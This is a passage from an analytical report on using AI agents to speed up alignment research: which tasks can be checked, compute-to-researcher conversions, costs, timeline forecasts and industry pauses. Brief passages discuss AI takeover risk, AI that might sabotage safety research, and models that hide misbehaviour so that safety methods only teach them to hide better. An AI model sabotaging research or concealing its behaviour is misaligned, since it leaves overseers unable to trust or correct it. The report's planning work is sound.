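Carlsmith thinks that automated empirical research can help with the rest. Agents could run a huge number of experiments on how to check AI work, and people could then use the best techniques on conceptual research. Companies also have good commercial reasons to work on checking, because its difficulty slows the automation of many other fields, including research on making AI more capable. He adds that the results could come too late, and that alignment research may be harder to check than most other science. People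 disagree even about which existing alignment research is good.

Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. That worked in April because the score showed which idea was best. Without a score, somebody has to read a paper for each extra attempt.

Some optimists expect mathematical theory to benefit most from AI agents. In May 2026, one of them predicted near-superhuman AI mathematicians by early 2027 and thought AI was improving much faster at mathematics than at AI research. Software can check a formal proof of any length, so people need to read only the statement it proves. This is the strongest answer to the problem of checking agents' work, but somebody still has to write a statement that captures what we want from a real AI system. That is conceptual work, which agents do least well, and the same optimist considers good specifications a bottleneck.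 Even a flawless proof about a simplified model could leave us knowing little about the system a company is about to release.

### Sort the tasks and estimate the checking

A team can use this evidence to sort its own agenda:

1. Divide the agenda into tasks that each end in one result somebody else could use.
2. For each task, write down how the team would know that the result was right. Mark the task automatable if a score or formal proof would settle it and the agents can't reach the answers. Mark it assistable if experts could judge the result but people have to make choices along the way. Mark it human-only if experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, or if the task is to decide what to trust.
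3. Estimate how long people would take to check each automatable task, as a share of the time a researcher would need to do it without AI. Count the time for building the score and the hidden test.
4. Divide that by the share of agent results the team expects to be usable. If a check takes 5% of the original time and one result in four is good, each usable result costs 20%.
5. Try the agents on a finished project whose answer isn't public, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and correct the estimates.

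Here is how the marks might look for the iterated amplification agenda in section 4:

| Result | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in which people solve hard tasks in pieces | Assistable | Agents can write the software and analyse the data, but people take part and interpret the results |
| First model trained with the method | Automatable | Mostly engineering, with test scores to check it |
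| Finished argument that teams of aligned assistants stay aligned | Human-only | Experts have to find it convincing, though agents could prove parts of it |
| Search for inputs that make the model misbehave | Automatable | People can usually recognise a failure when they see one |
| Three more training rounds | Assistable | A person supervises each round |
| Independent replication and review | Split | Agents can repeat the experiments, and people do the review |

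When an agent searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, someone can confirm in minutes any that it finds. A search that finds none is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

The marks also give the human effort that a whole programme still needs:

human effort = W × (a × c + b ÷ u + h)

where

- W is the required effort in researcher-years;
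- a, b and h are the shares of it that are automatable, assistable and human-only;
- c is the checking time from step 4, as a fraction;
- u is how many times faster AI tools make the assistable work.

Suppose 30% of the example is automatable, 50% is assistable and 20% is human-only. The overall multiplier from Section 7 is 2. If tools don't speed up the human-only part, they must speed up the rest by a factor u of about 2.7 to reach that multiplier. The table shows the human effort and the time it takes 800 researchers in a field growing 21% a year, without the other corrections.

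| Checking time | Human researcher-years | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,940 | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 2,090 | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 2,240 | 2.2 years |
| 37.5% | 2,500 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 2,690 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 3,440 | 3.1 years |

At 37.5%, agents save no time, because a researcher with AI tools could do the automatable tasks just as quickly. Even with no checking, the programme would finish its parallel work only about five months sooner than with tools alone, and the longest chain would still take 3 years unless agents shortened it. The gain may be even smaller because of the double counting described in section 7.

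Checking becomes the main limit if agents get very productive. At section 1's rate of 1,000 researcher-years of AI work a week, agents would produce 52,000 a year. If all 800 researchers did nothing but check, each would have to check 65 researcher-years of work a year, or one about every four working days. Kirgis and colleagues' experts needed days just to decide that a single paper wasn't good enough.

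The largest saving in the example comes from finding good measures for work that now has none. With checking at 10%, moving a tenth of the programme from human-only to automatable saves 450 researcher-years, while eliminating checking saves only 150. The larger saving depends on the new measure being sound, because agents can raise a flawed score just as quickly as a sound one.

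## Convert inference compute into researcher-equivalents

Once a team knows which tasks agents can do, it can estimate how much of that work its inference compute (the computing power that runs trained models, including AI agents) could support. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI labour that yields as much research progress as one human researcher. Most of the inputs to the conversion are easier to measure than they were in 2023, but the number of tokens (short words or parts of words) an agent has to write to match a researcher is still mostly a guess. If that guess is off by a factor of ten, the answer is too.

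### The conversion

researcher-equivalents = (Q ÷ k) × h × q

where

- Q is the number of tokens that all the agents together write per second;
- k is the number of tokens an agent writes to do what a researcher does in one second of work;
- h is 4.38, because agents can run for all 8,760 hours of the year and a researcher works about 2,000;
- q is the share of the agents' work that is good enough to use.

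Suppose 1,000 agents each write 38 tokens a second, 100 tokens match a second of a researcher's work (k = 100), and a quarter of the work is usable (q = 0.25). Agents running all year work 8,760 hours, 4.38 times a researcher's 2,000. The agents are then worth about 38,000 ÷ 100 × 4.38 × 0.25 = 416 researchers, if people have time to check what they produce. If k is measured on finished, accepted work, it already accounts for the failures, so q should be 1.

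The same total can come from many slow agents or a few fast ones. If each agent writes s tokens a second and p agents work together as one researcher, there are Q ÷ (s × p) researchers, each working s × p ÷ k times as fast as a person. Extra agents help with parallel work, but only faster ones shorten the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order.

### Finnveden's example

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a developer that trains a model on a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year and then runs copies of it on the same chips. He estimated that the copies would together write about 23 million tokens a second, with each copy writing about 50. He assumed that 100 tokens equal one researcher-second and that ten streams of text make up one researcher.

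Ten streams at 50 tokens a second produce 500 tokens a second. If 100 tokens equal one second of human work, each AI researcher does five seconds of work every second. Finnveden multiplied this by three because people work 8 hours a day and chips run for 24, which makes each AI researcher 15 times as fast as a person. He calculated the number of researchers by dividing 23 million by 100, which gives 230,000, and then by 15, which gives about 15,000.

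He seems to have made a mistake in that last step. The 15 includes the extra hours but the 230,000 doesn't, so he should have divided by 5, which gives 46,000. Counting streams gives the same answer, since 23 million ÷ 50 is 460,000 streams, or 46,000 groups of ten. His inputs give 46,000 researchers at 15 times human speed, which equals 690,000 people, not the 225,000 his final figures imply. With a 2,000-hour working year, which allows for weekends and holidays, the speed is about 22 times human and the total is about a million people.

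A factor of three matters less than the 100 tokens, a number Finnveden said he had more or less made up. He gave several other caveats:

- If the work depends on human supervision, the supervisors may be too slow or too few. He imagined agents inventing new programming languages and a person then having to judge whether one line of the resulting code is dangerous.
- AI systems have a different mix of talents from people, so no single number of tokens replaces a researcher. It might be more realistic to assume that tasks become automatable one at a time, and that each is then cheap to repeat.
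- Developers may not be able to make AI systems that are both safe and this productive. Even if they do, it takes more evidence to be confident that a system is safe than for it to be safe.
- The amount of work people can safely hand over depends on how much alignment research they have done beforehand.
- Thieves could steal the models, and a developer may not be able to afford to keep them unreleased.

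### What the inputs look like in 2026

| Input | Finnveden, 2023 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per second by each agent | 50 | 8 to 38 on document work, 215 in an Nvidia test |
| Agents running at once | 460,000 | 33 to 167 million, on chips that could ship from 2025 to 2027 |
| Tokens per researcher-second | 100 | No direct measurement |

The lower speeds come from *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), in which agents answered questions about an archive of scanned financial records. Dividing the tokens they wrote by the time they took gives 38 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5.5, 31 for Gemini 4 Argon and 8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Nvidia reached 215 tokens a second per user on the open model Kimi K3, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı*. Nvidia was measuring its own chips, while the agents probably spent part of their time waiting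 for tools.

The number of agents comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which projects how many chips manufacturers could make, based on shipments of the memory those chips need. Top-tier agents running nonstop on this hardware would supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week, so this equals the 33 to 167 million agents in the table. These are limits on what the hardware could do, and slow data centre construction could delay reaching them. No company seems to have published how many agents it has working on research, let alone on alignment.

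The chips may also deliver less than such models predict. Epoch AI estimates chips' capacity for running agents from their specifications. When it tested one of Nvidia's newest chips on Kimi K3, the real output was about half the estimate. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the work, adds that the estimates don't account for how mature the software is. Anyone who starts from chip specifications should probably halve the result.

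We can only guess how many tokens equal one second of a researcher's work. If the number is 100, an agent that writes 38 tokens a second does 0.38 researcher-hours of work in an hour. If it is 1,000, the agent does about 0.04, and if it is 20, about 1.9. This exchange rate, the researcher-hours of useful work in one agent-hour, is easier to work with than tokens because a team can measure it directly. Suppose a task took a researcher 40 hours. Four agents try it for 40 hours each, one succeeds, and a colleague spends 8 hours working out which one. The agents did 40 researcher-hours of useful work in 160 agent-hours, so the exchange rate is 0.25, and each hour of checking covered 20 agent-hours.

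### More agents or faster agents

Operators can usually run more agents on the same chips if each one runs more slowly. According to NVIDIA, AA-AgentPerf, a test from Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can run while each keeps up a required speed. A team looking for jailbreaks should choose more agents, but it should choose faster ones for a step that the rest of the programme is waiting for.

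An agent's thinking speed relative to a person's depends mostly on whether several streams can work on the same line of thought. The table uses Finnveden's 100 tokens and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Streams per researcher | 38 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second | 215 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 9.4 times |
| 10 | 17 times | 22 times | 94 times |

In the iterated amplification agenda from section 4, thinking took up 14 of the longest chain's 30 months. If agents could do all of it, a speed of 1.7 would cut the chain to about 24 months, and a speed of 17 would cut it to about 17 months. Raising the speed from 17 to 94 would save less than one more month. If the thinking is the kind Soares describes, which one mind has to do in order, the top row of the table is the better guide.

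### What an agent-hour costs

The best price estimate for alignment work is still Anthropic's $22 per agent-hour, from the April experiment described in section 8, which includes model training as well as tokens. At that price, a million dollars buys about 45,000 agent-hours, or 23 agent-years of 2,000 hours each, before any discount for quality.

An agent-year therefore costs about $44,000. At an exchange rate of 0.25, four agent-years replace one researcher-year and cost $176,000, not much less than the $200,000 salary in section 1's example. The comparison favors the human a little, because the salary excludes the cost of training models, which a human researcher would also need to do. But at that rate, the agents' main advantage is that a team can have a thousand of them next week.

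A 2026 Redwood Research post puts the cost of frontier models at about 3% of human cost on tasks long enough that the models succeed half the time, and finds that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. If 3% covers only one attempt, each success costs about 6% of human cost, plus the time people spend checking which attempts succeeded.

Hourly price can also be misleading. At list prices, the document agents cost about $13 an hour with Opus 5.5, $8 with Argon and $3 with Sol. But an attempt cost $2.45 with Argon and $1.56 with Opus, because Argon took more than twice as long. Cost per accepted result is a better comparison.

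### Whether agents are getting cheaper

A programme that starts in December 2026 would buy most of its agent-hours after prices have changed, and estimates of how quickly prices are falling differ across studies.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the decline is fastest just after a capability appears, at about 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% after two years.

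*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method and finds a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. It also finds that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He compares list prices per token across hundreds of models, adjusting for ability, and finds that prices fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall at all in the last seven months. The price per completed task matters more here, but he can't tell whether it rose or fell because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, taken in the summer of 2026. He also says his data can't be used to test Roodman's result because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier.

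Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Roodman's price is what someone pays if they always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's is closer to what the whole market charges. A team running routine experiments can switch like that, but a team whose task only the newest agents can do pays the frontier price, which hasn't been falling. Companies also tune their models to popular benchmarks, so the price of research work may fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

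The table shows what the $22 agent-hour would cost after one year under each estimate. Part of the $22 paid for training, which will probably not get cheaper as quickly.

| Change over a year | Price per agent-hour | Agent-years per million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | $22.00 | 23 |
| 40% fall (Zhu, per token) | $13.20 | 38 |
| 5-fold fall (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | $4.40 | 114 |
| 13-fold fall (Roodman) | $1.69 | 295 |

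### The ceiling set by checking

Cheaper agents don't help once people have no time left to check their work. Suppose the 800 researchers in the example spend half their time checking, or 800,000 hours a year, and each hour covers 20 agent-hours. They can then check 16 million agent-hours a year, or 8,000 agent-years, which cost about $350 million at $22 an hour. About 1,830 agents running day and night would produce that much. If the price fell 13-fold, the bill would drop to $27 million, but the researchers could still check only 8,000 agent-years.

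On the same assumptions, the 460,000 streams in Finnveden's example would need about 100,000 full-time checkers, more than a hundred times the whole field.

The figure of 20 is a guess, and the ceiling is proportional to it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had 144 hours for each paper. If an expert's review took two working days, an hour of checking covered only nine agent-hours. A hidden test with a reliable score might let an hour of checking cover hundreds of agent-hours.

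Human code review has become the new bottleneck in Anthropic's engineering, according to The Decoder. Anthropic expects a similar shift in alignment research, where evaluating experiments will replace finding promising ideas as the main constraint.

AI can take over some of the checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic analysis which found that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot. Even if that let people skip a third of the work, the ceiling would rise only from 8,000 agent-years to 12,000, and the remaining bugs may be the hardest to find. Agents can also repeat experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a test of reproducing published papers' results from their code and data, agents went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly full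 marks fifteen months later. Repeating experiments catches results that don't replicate, but not experiments that measure the wrong thing.

Section 8 assumed that 30% of the example's 5,000 researcher-years can be automated. The table shows what it would take for agents to do those 1,500 researcher-years, assuming an hour of checking covers 20 agent-hours. The last column gives the time for the whole programme's parallel work, calculated as in section 8.

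| Researcher-hours per agent-hour | Agent-years | Cost at $22 an hour | Researcher-years of checking | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | $66 million | 75 | 2.1 years |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | $132 million | 150 | 2.1 years |
| 0.25 | 6,000 | $264 million | 300 | 2.2 years |
| 0.1 | 15,000 | $660 million | 750 | 2.6 years |
| 0.05 | 30,000 | $1.3 billion | 1,500 | 3.1 years |

With AI tools and no independent agents, the parallel work takes 2.5 years. Agents therefore save time only if each one does more than about 0.13 researcher-hours of work per hour. Above that rate, better agents make the programme much cheaper but hardly any faster, because the other 70% of the work still needs people.

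### What alignment agents compete with

To reach his total, Finnveden assumes that a developer uses its whole training cluster for alignment, which he ties to a pause in building more capable models (section 10). Giving alignment 1% of the cluster would leave about 10,000 of his million researcher-equivalents, twelve times the size of the field in the example.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common assumption that a company will train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies there, because most new computing power goes to serving customers, whose profit has to pay for training and experiments. Customers also increasingly want the agents that alignment teams want, ones that can work through long tasks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such agents now dominate the traffic on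 commercial AI services. When a company can sell every agent-hour it can produce, each hour it spends on alignment costs it the full price in lost sales.

Capabilities research also competes for these agents. Anthropic's estimate of 6% for safety work in one July week is only a rough guide to alignment's share of them, because it covers experiments as well. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also track how much of their research spending goes to machines instead of people, and whether oversight keeps pace with automated research. An outsider could use both measures to estimate the checking ceiling.

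The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A team with a constant share of that capacity could therefore run more than four times as many copies of the same model. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, partly because the switch to Nvidia's current generation of chips gave an unusually large gain.

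Alignment needs only a small share of inference compute as long as people check the work at a rate near 20 agent-hours per hour. A company with a tenth of the hardware behind Li and Bye's lower figure could run about 3.3 million top-tier agents. Keeping half the field busy checking would take 1,830 agents, or about one in 1,800. Those agents would cost $350 million, about 0.01% of the $2.6 trillion a year that Li and Bye think the industry could earn if it sold a fifth of its compute at current prices. If AI systems did nearly all the checking, alignment could use as many agents as anyone would pay for, and its share of compute would become a serious limit.

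### Two common errors

The first error is to count every token an agent processes as research. An agent rereads its whole history at each step, so most of its tokens are old text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that in a set of coding runs on Kimi K3, about 90% of the tokens were reread text and only 3.6% were new output, though the output made up 54% of the cost. In the archive test, Opus 5.5 processed about 2.5 million tokens per attempt and wrote 16,100. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, the tokens processed would equal nearly seven hours of research, while the tokens written would equal less than three minutes.

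Extra tokens don't necessarily produce extra work either. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that using several agents together multiplied the cost of a data-analysis task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the kind of model.

The second error is to apply one exchange rate to every task. The cost of a single data-analysis task ranged from about 5 cents with the cheapest model to $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use also varies widely between coding problems and between repeated runs of the same problem. Research tasks probably vary at least as much.

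A team needs a separate conversion rate for each kind of task, and the rate for human-only tasks is zero at any price. If it measured a rate of 0.5 researcher-years per agent-year on searches for jailbreaks and applied it to the whole example, it would conclude that 10,000 agent-years, costing $440 million, could replace all 5,000 researcher-years. But a fifth of the programme is human-only, and those 1,000 researcher-years would take the growing field about 1.1 years even if agents did everything else and nobody had to check their work.

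## Compare the finish date with a deadline that AI also moves

The AI that speeds up alignment researchers also speeds up the people who build more capable AI, so the deadline comes earlier too. In section 7, AI tools that doubled researchers' output brought the example's finish forward to May 2029, but only if they also shortened the longest chain. Whether May 2029 is soon enough depends on how far the same tools bring the deadline forward.

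### Current forecasts

Several AI timeline forecasts became much shorter in November 2026, mostly in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

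In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. His version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies. The group's methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but these deserve some caution too, because the group hasn't worked out why the model was so wrong.

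Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November lectures that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". According to the magazine, they belong to a small community in which most people still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

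Others expect much slower progress. The AI researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on a podcast in late November, and Patel (2026) summarises their final positions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Naam calculates from company data that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives durations more than 30 times as long.

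Naam's gap is real, but its size depends on the 80% success threshold. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, so a team that can easily discard failures can already delegate much longer tasks than that threshold implies.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
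| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | High risk within three years |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| METR's panel, August 2025 | AI progress three times as fast | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 |

Mowshowitz's figure comes from his post *Quickly, There's No Time*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The forecasts cover different events, and the research deadline falls before all of them because developers need time to build the results into their systems. A programme that finishes in May 2029 would miss a deadline at the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks a deadline that early is more likely than not, and Erdil puts the chance at about one in five.

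### If both kinds of research go twice as fast

Suppose the deadline is three years away at the old pace of progress, in December 2029. If capabilities research goes twice as fast, the deadline moves to June 2028, 1.5 years from the start. If AI also doubles the output of alignment researchers, it might seem that nothing has changed. But the field has less time to grow:

researcher-years by the deadline = m × N₀(e^(rD/c) − 1) ÷ r

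where

- m is the AI multiplier for alignment research;
- D is the time to the deadline at the old pace;
- c is how many times faster capabilities research goes;
- N₀ and r are the starting workforce and growth rate from section 2.

If AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and progress toward the deadline, a deadline three years away arrives in 1.5 years. In that time, a field of 800 researchers growing 21% a year completes 1,389 researcher-years, which AI doubles to 2,778. Without AI, the field would have completed 3,238 over the full three years. Output is 14% lower with AI because the field has less time to grow.

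The loss is limited. As long as both kinds of research speed up equally, the field gets at least 2,400 researcher-years done, which is what 800 people would do in three years with no growth.

The shorter deadline does more harm to steps that must be done in order. The example's 3-year chain of these steps would only just have met the old deadline, and half of it fits into the new 1.5 years. Even the 2.25-year chain from section 7, which AI tools have already shortened, finishes nine months late. This is the danger Soares described (section 4), except that here the time is lost even though alignment research has sped up just as much.

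The table shows what happens at other speeds.

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Deadline | Researcher-years if alignment speeds up equally | Multiplier needed to match 3,238 | Multiplier needed to complete 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | December 2029 | 3,238 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.17 times | July 2029 | 3,090 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | June 2028 | 2,778 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 times | December 2027 | 2,644 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

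If capabilities research doubles its pace and alignment researchers get a multiplier of only 1.4, the low end of the range in section 7, they complete 1,945 researcher-years. That is 40% fewer than if AI had helped neither group.

The 1.17 is the ratio of OpenAI's rate of progress, 16.4 points a year, to Epoch AI's estimate of 14. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have improved at that rate since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's estimate covers the period since late 2024. The ratio is rough because the periods differ and the indexes differ slightly.

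A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gave a similar result. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the agents make it about 1.7 times as productive, and by Greenblatt's rule from section 7, research goes 1.3 times as fast. The deadline would then be about 2.3 years away. At Anthropic's measured pace, it would be about 1.6 years away.

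Acceleration could also continue. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop it within 12 months, but METR isn't confident in that assessment. If capabilities research starts at double the old pace and its speed doubles every year, three years of progress take about 12 months. With an equal speed-up, alignment researchers would still complete about 2,680 researcher-years, but they would have a third as much calendar time for the chain.

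This applies only to deadlines estimated at the old pace. The AI Futures dates already include the speed-up, so halving the time until those dates would count the speed-up twice.

### Which research AI speeds up first

The symmetric case may be too kind to alignment. One forecaster, who spent about a week on the question, argues that most kinds of capabilities research will go ten times faster before safety research does. The argument gives three main reasons:

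- Capabilities researchers get clearer feedback, because a benchmark score or a faster training run shows whether an idea worked.
- More of their work is engineering, which AI does better than it finds new insights.
- AI companies have more to gain from automating it.

The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then took a weighted average. A higher score means AI should speed up that area sooner. The scores combine the forecaster's judgement with ratings from three chatbots, so they aren't measurements.

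| Area | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training (the later stages of training) | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| Control of untrusted AI | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
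| Supervision of AI smarter than people | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The weighted averages are 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety, though the forecaster warns that they are sensitive to the weights. Compute is the biggest factor in safety's favour, because safety research needs less of it and so should benefit more from extra labour. But with the published scores, compute's weight would have to more than double to make the averages equal. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to that weight, though not to errors in the scores.

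The method leaves out how easily work divides among many agents and where people have to make decisions. It also assumes that AI might sabotage safety research but would rarely sabotage capabilities research. If AI systems have no tendency to sabotage research, part of the gap disappears.

OpenAI's data only partly support the forecast. Agents monitor training runs successfully 79% of the time, but they succeed at only 25% of coding tasks for systems that run trained models, which resemble the work that came second on the forecaster's list. They also succeed at only 29% of tasks that involve building environments to train and evaluate models. Alignment researchers need many such environments, so their speed-up may lag. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

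According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), pre-training researchers credited AI with some of the insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released on 18 November. Staff who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. This fits the claim that safety will lag, but it contradicts the ranking that puts pre-training near the bottom. The evidence comes from a few interviews at one company.

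Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may also be harder to speed up because its results are harder to check. If AI systems hide their misbehaviour, researchers may not be able to tell whether a safety method has worked or has only taught the model to hide better. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare staff surveys and test results for safety and capabilities teams to find out which kind of research AI is helping more. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

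There are also reasons to expect alignment research to keep up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) points out that an automated AI researcher, which the company aims to have by March 2028, can also be an automated alignment researcher. Much alignment work also needs the same skills as other AI research (section 8). Cheap labour helps most where compute isn't the limit, so theory would benefit if AI becomes good at it.

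A company can also choose to shift effort toward safety. Recorded working time on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September, far faster than the 21% a year that the example assumes. The forecaster also suggests that companies could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before capabilities researchers get it. Anthropic has been finishing a new internal model every month or two, so a month's head start would be a large advantage.

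Finnveden expected AI to become useful for both kinds of research at around the same time. He wrote in 2023 that once AI could speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence would be only months or years away. On that view, even a small difference in timing matters, because the period between that speedup and superintelligence is short.

### Most of the work comes at the end

When output keeps growing, a large share of the total is produced just before the deadline. The table divides up the work of a three-year programme in a field that grows 21% a year. In the last column, AI also doubles each researcher's output every year, starting from no help.

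| Period | Growth only | AI doubles output each year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 27% | 11% |
| Second year | 33% | 26% |
| Third year | 40% | 63% |
| Last six months alone | 21% | 38% |

With the doubling, the field completes about 11,900 researcher-years in three years, more than twice what the example needs. About 7,500 of those come in the third year, so in theory the field could start late and still finish on time.

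That plan is fragile. If the deadline comes three months early, the field loses 21% of its output, compared with 11% when only headcount grows. An error of three months would be small, since forecasters have just moved their dates by a year or more. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A team that saves all its effort for a final sprint can fail either way, because it may guess the wrong year.

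The last year's work would also be the hardest to check. An average of about 1,290 people would have to direct and review 7,500 researcher-years of work, or nearly six researcher-years each. Many of them would have to judge unfamiliar results while their companies were preparing to train the next model.

Early work is still worth doing if it makes the later work go faster. The forecaster suggests several preparations:

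- Turn vague problems into ones with a measurable result.
- Write detailed research proposals that agents could carry out.
- Publish failed experiments and internal notes, because AI systems have much less public material to learn from in safety than in capabilities.
- Build the software for automated research now, so that a team can plug in a better model when one arrives.

The first steps of the longest chain also belong on the list, because no amount of labour in the last year can replace them.

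On the other hand, early technical work may be wasted if AI systems soon become good enough at every part of alignment research to redo it in weeks. Finnveden accepts this possibility and concludes that agreements to slow down may matter more than today's technical results, because developers would have to prepare the agreements in advance. He also warns that AI may give little help with some kinds of alignment research before it becomes dangerous, in which case early human work would make up most of that research.

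Suppose a preparation takes 100 researcher-years in 2027 and makes the third year's 7,500 researcher-years 2% more productive, a gain of 150. If output grew only with headcount, the third year would produce 1,290 researcher-years, and a 2% gain would add 26, less than the preparation took. The case for preparing is therefore strongest for those who expect a large final surge, so long as the preparation doesn't depend on the surge arriving on time.

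### Buying time by slowing down

In Finnveden's model, a developer with a lead over its rivals moves as fast as they do until a more capable system would carry a significant risk of takeover. It then stops capabilities work and puts all its computing power into alignment until the others catch up. With his inputs from section 9, each month of that lead provides about 80,000 researcher-years of AI labour, 16 times as many as in the whole example.

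The chain of sequential steps limits how much this labour would help. If AI did the thinking 15 times as fast as people, the 18 months of thinking in the example's chain would take just over one month. The 18 months of waiting would remain, so the developer would need a lead of about 19 months. The estimates in section 6 put the best open-weight models between 4 and 11 months behind the most advanced closed ones, and a leader's closest rival is probably closer behind than that. The developer would also lose its lead if someone stole its model.

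A company doesn't need a lead to slow down if its rivals slow down too. In the September essay that proposed embedded evaluators (section 6), Amodei called for companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Amodei's company is for October, a month after his call.

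The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Its longer plan, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, would use global rules to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and open training methods and data centres to scientists and inspectors. Ten more years would make a big difference in this calculation. If the field kept growing 21% a year, it would complete about 46,000 researcher-years in 13 years without help from AI, though it would need about 9,500 people by the end.

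Supporters of a pause disagree about when to slow down. A one-month pause today gives alignment researchers whose output has doubled about 130 researcher-years. A one-month pause much later, with AI as productive as in Finnveden's model, would give hundreds of times more, which is a reason to wait. But training runs and reviews take the same calendar time in either month, and Christiano argues that developers should probably slow down now so that they have the security and governance to slow down later. Opponents of an early pause reply that "people still won't understand what's at stake", a line Patel quotes.

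A slowdown in AI development also slows alignment research if companies stop running their best models, because alignment researchers use those models as tools. If companies only stop training more capable models, researchers can keep using the existing ones.

### What an extra year helps most

Suppose companies agree to stop improving their models for a year, and the deadline in the doubled-speed case moves from June 2028 to June 2029. Alignment researchers keep a multiplier of 2. The table shows the effect of this pause. The rows for new researchers use the training lags from section 3 and leave out AI's help.

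| | Deadline June 2028 | Deadline June 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years completed | 2,778 | 5,124 |
| Longest chain, if it takes 2.25 years | Two-thirds done | Finished |
| Added by 100 reassigned machine-learning staff | 125 | 225 |
| Added by 100 researchers from other fields | 50 | 150 |
| Added by 100 novices | 0 | 60 |
| Chance that the effort is enough | 37% | 51% |

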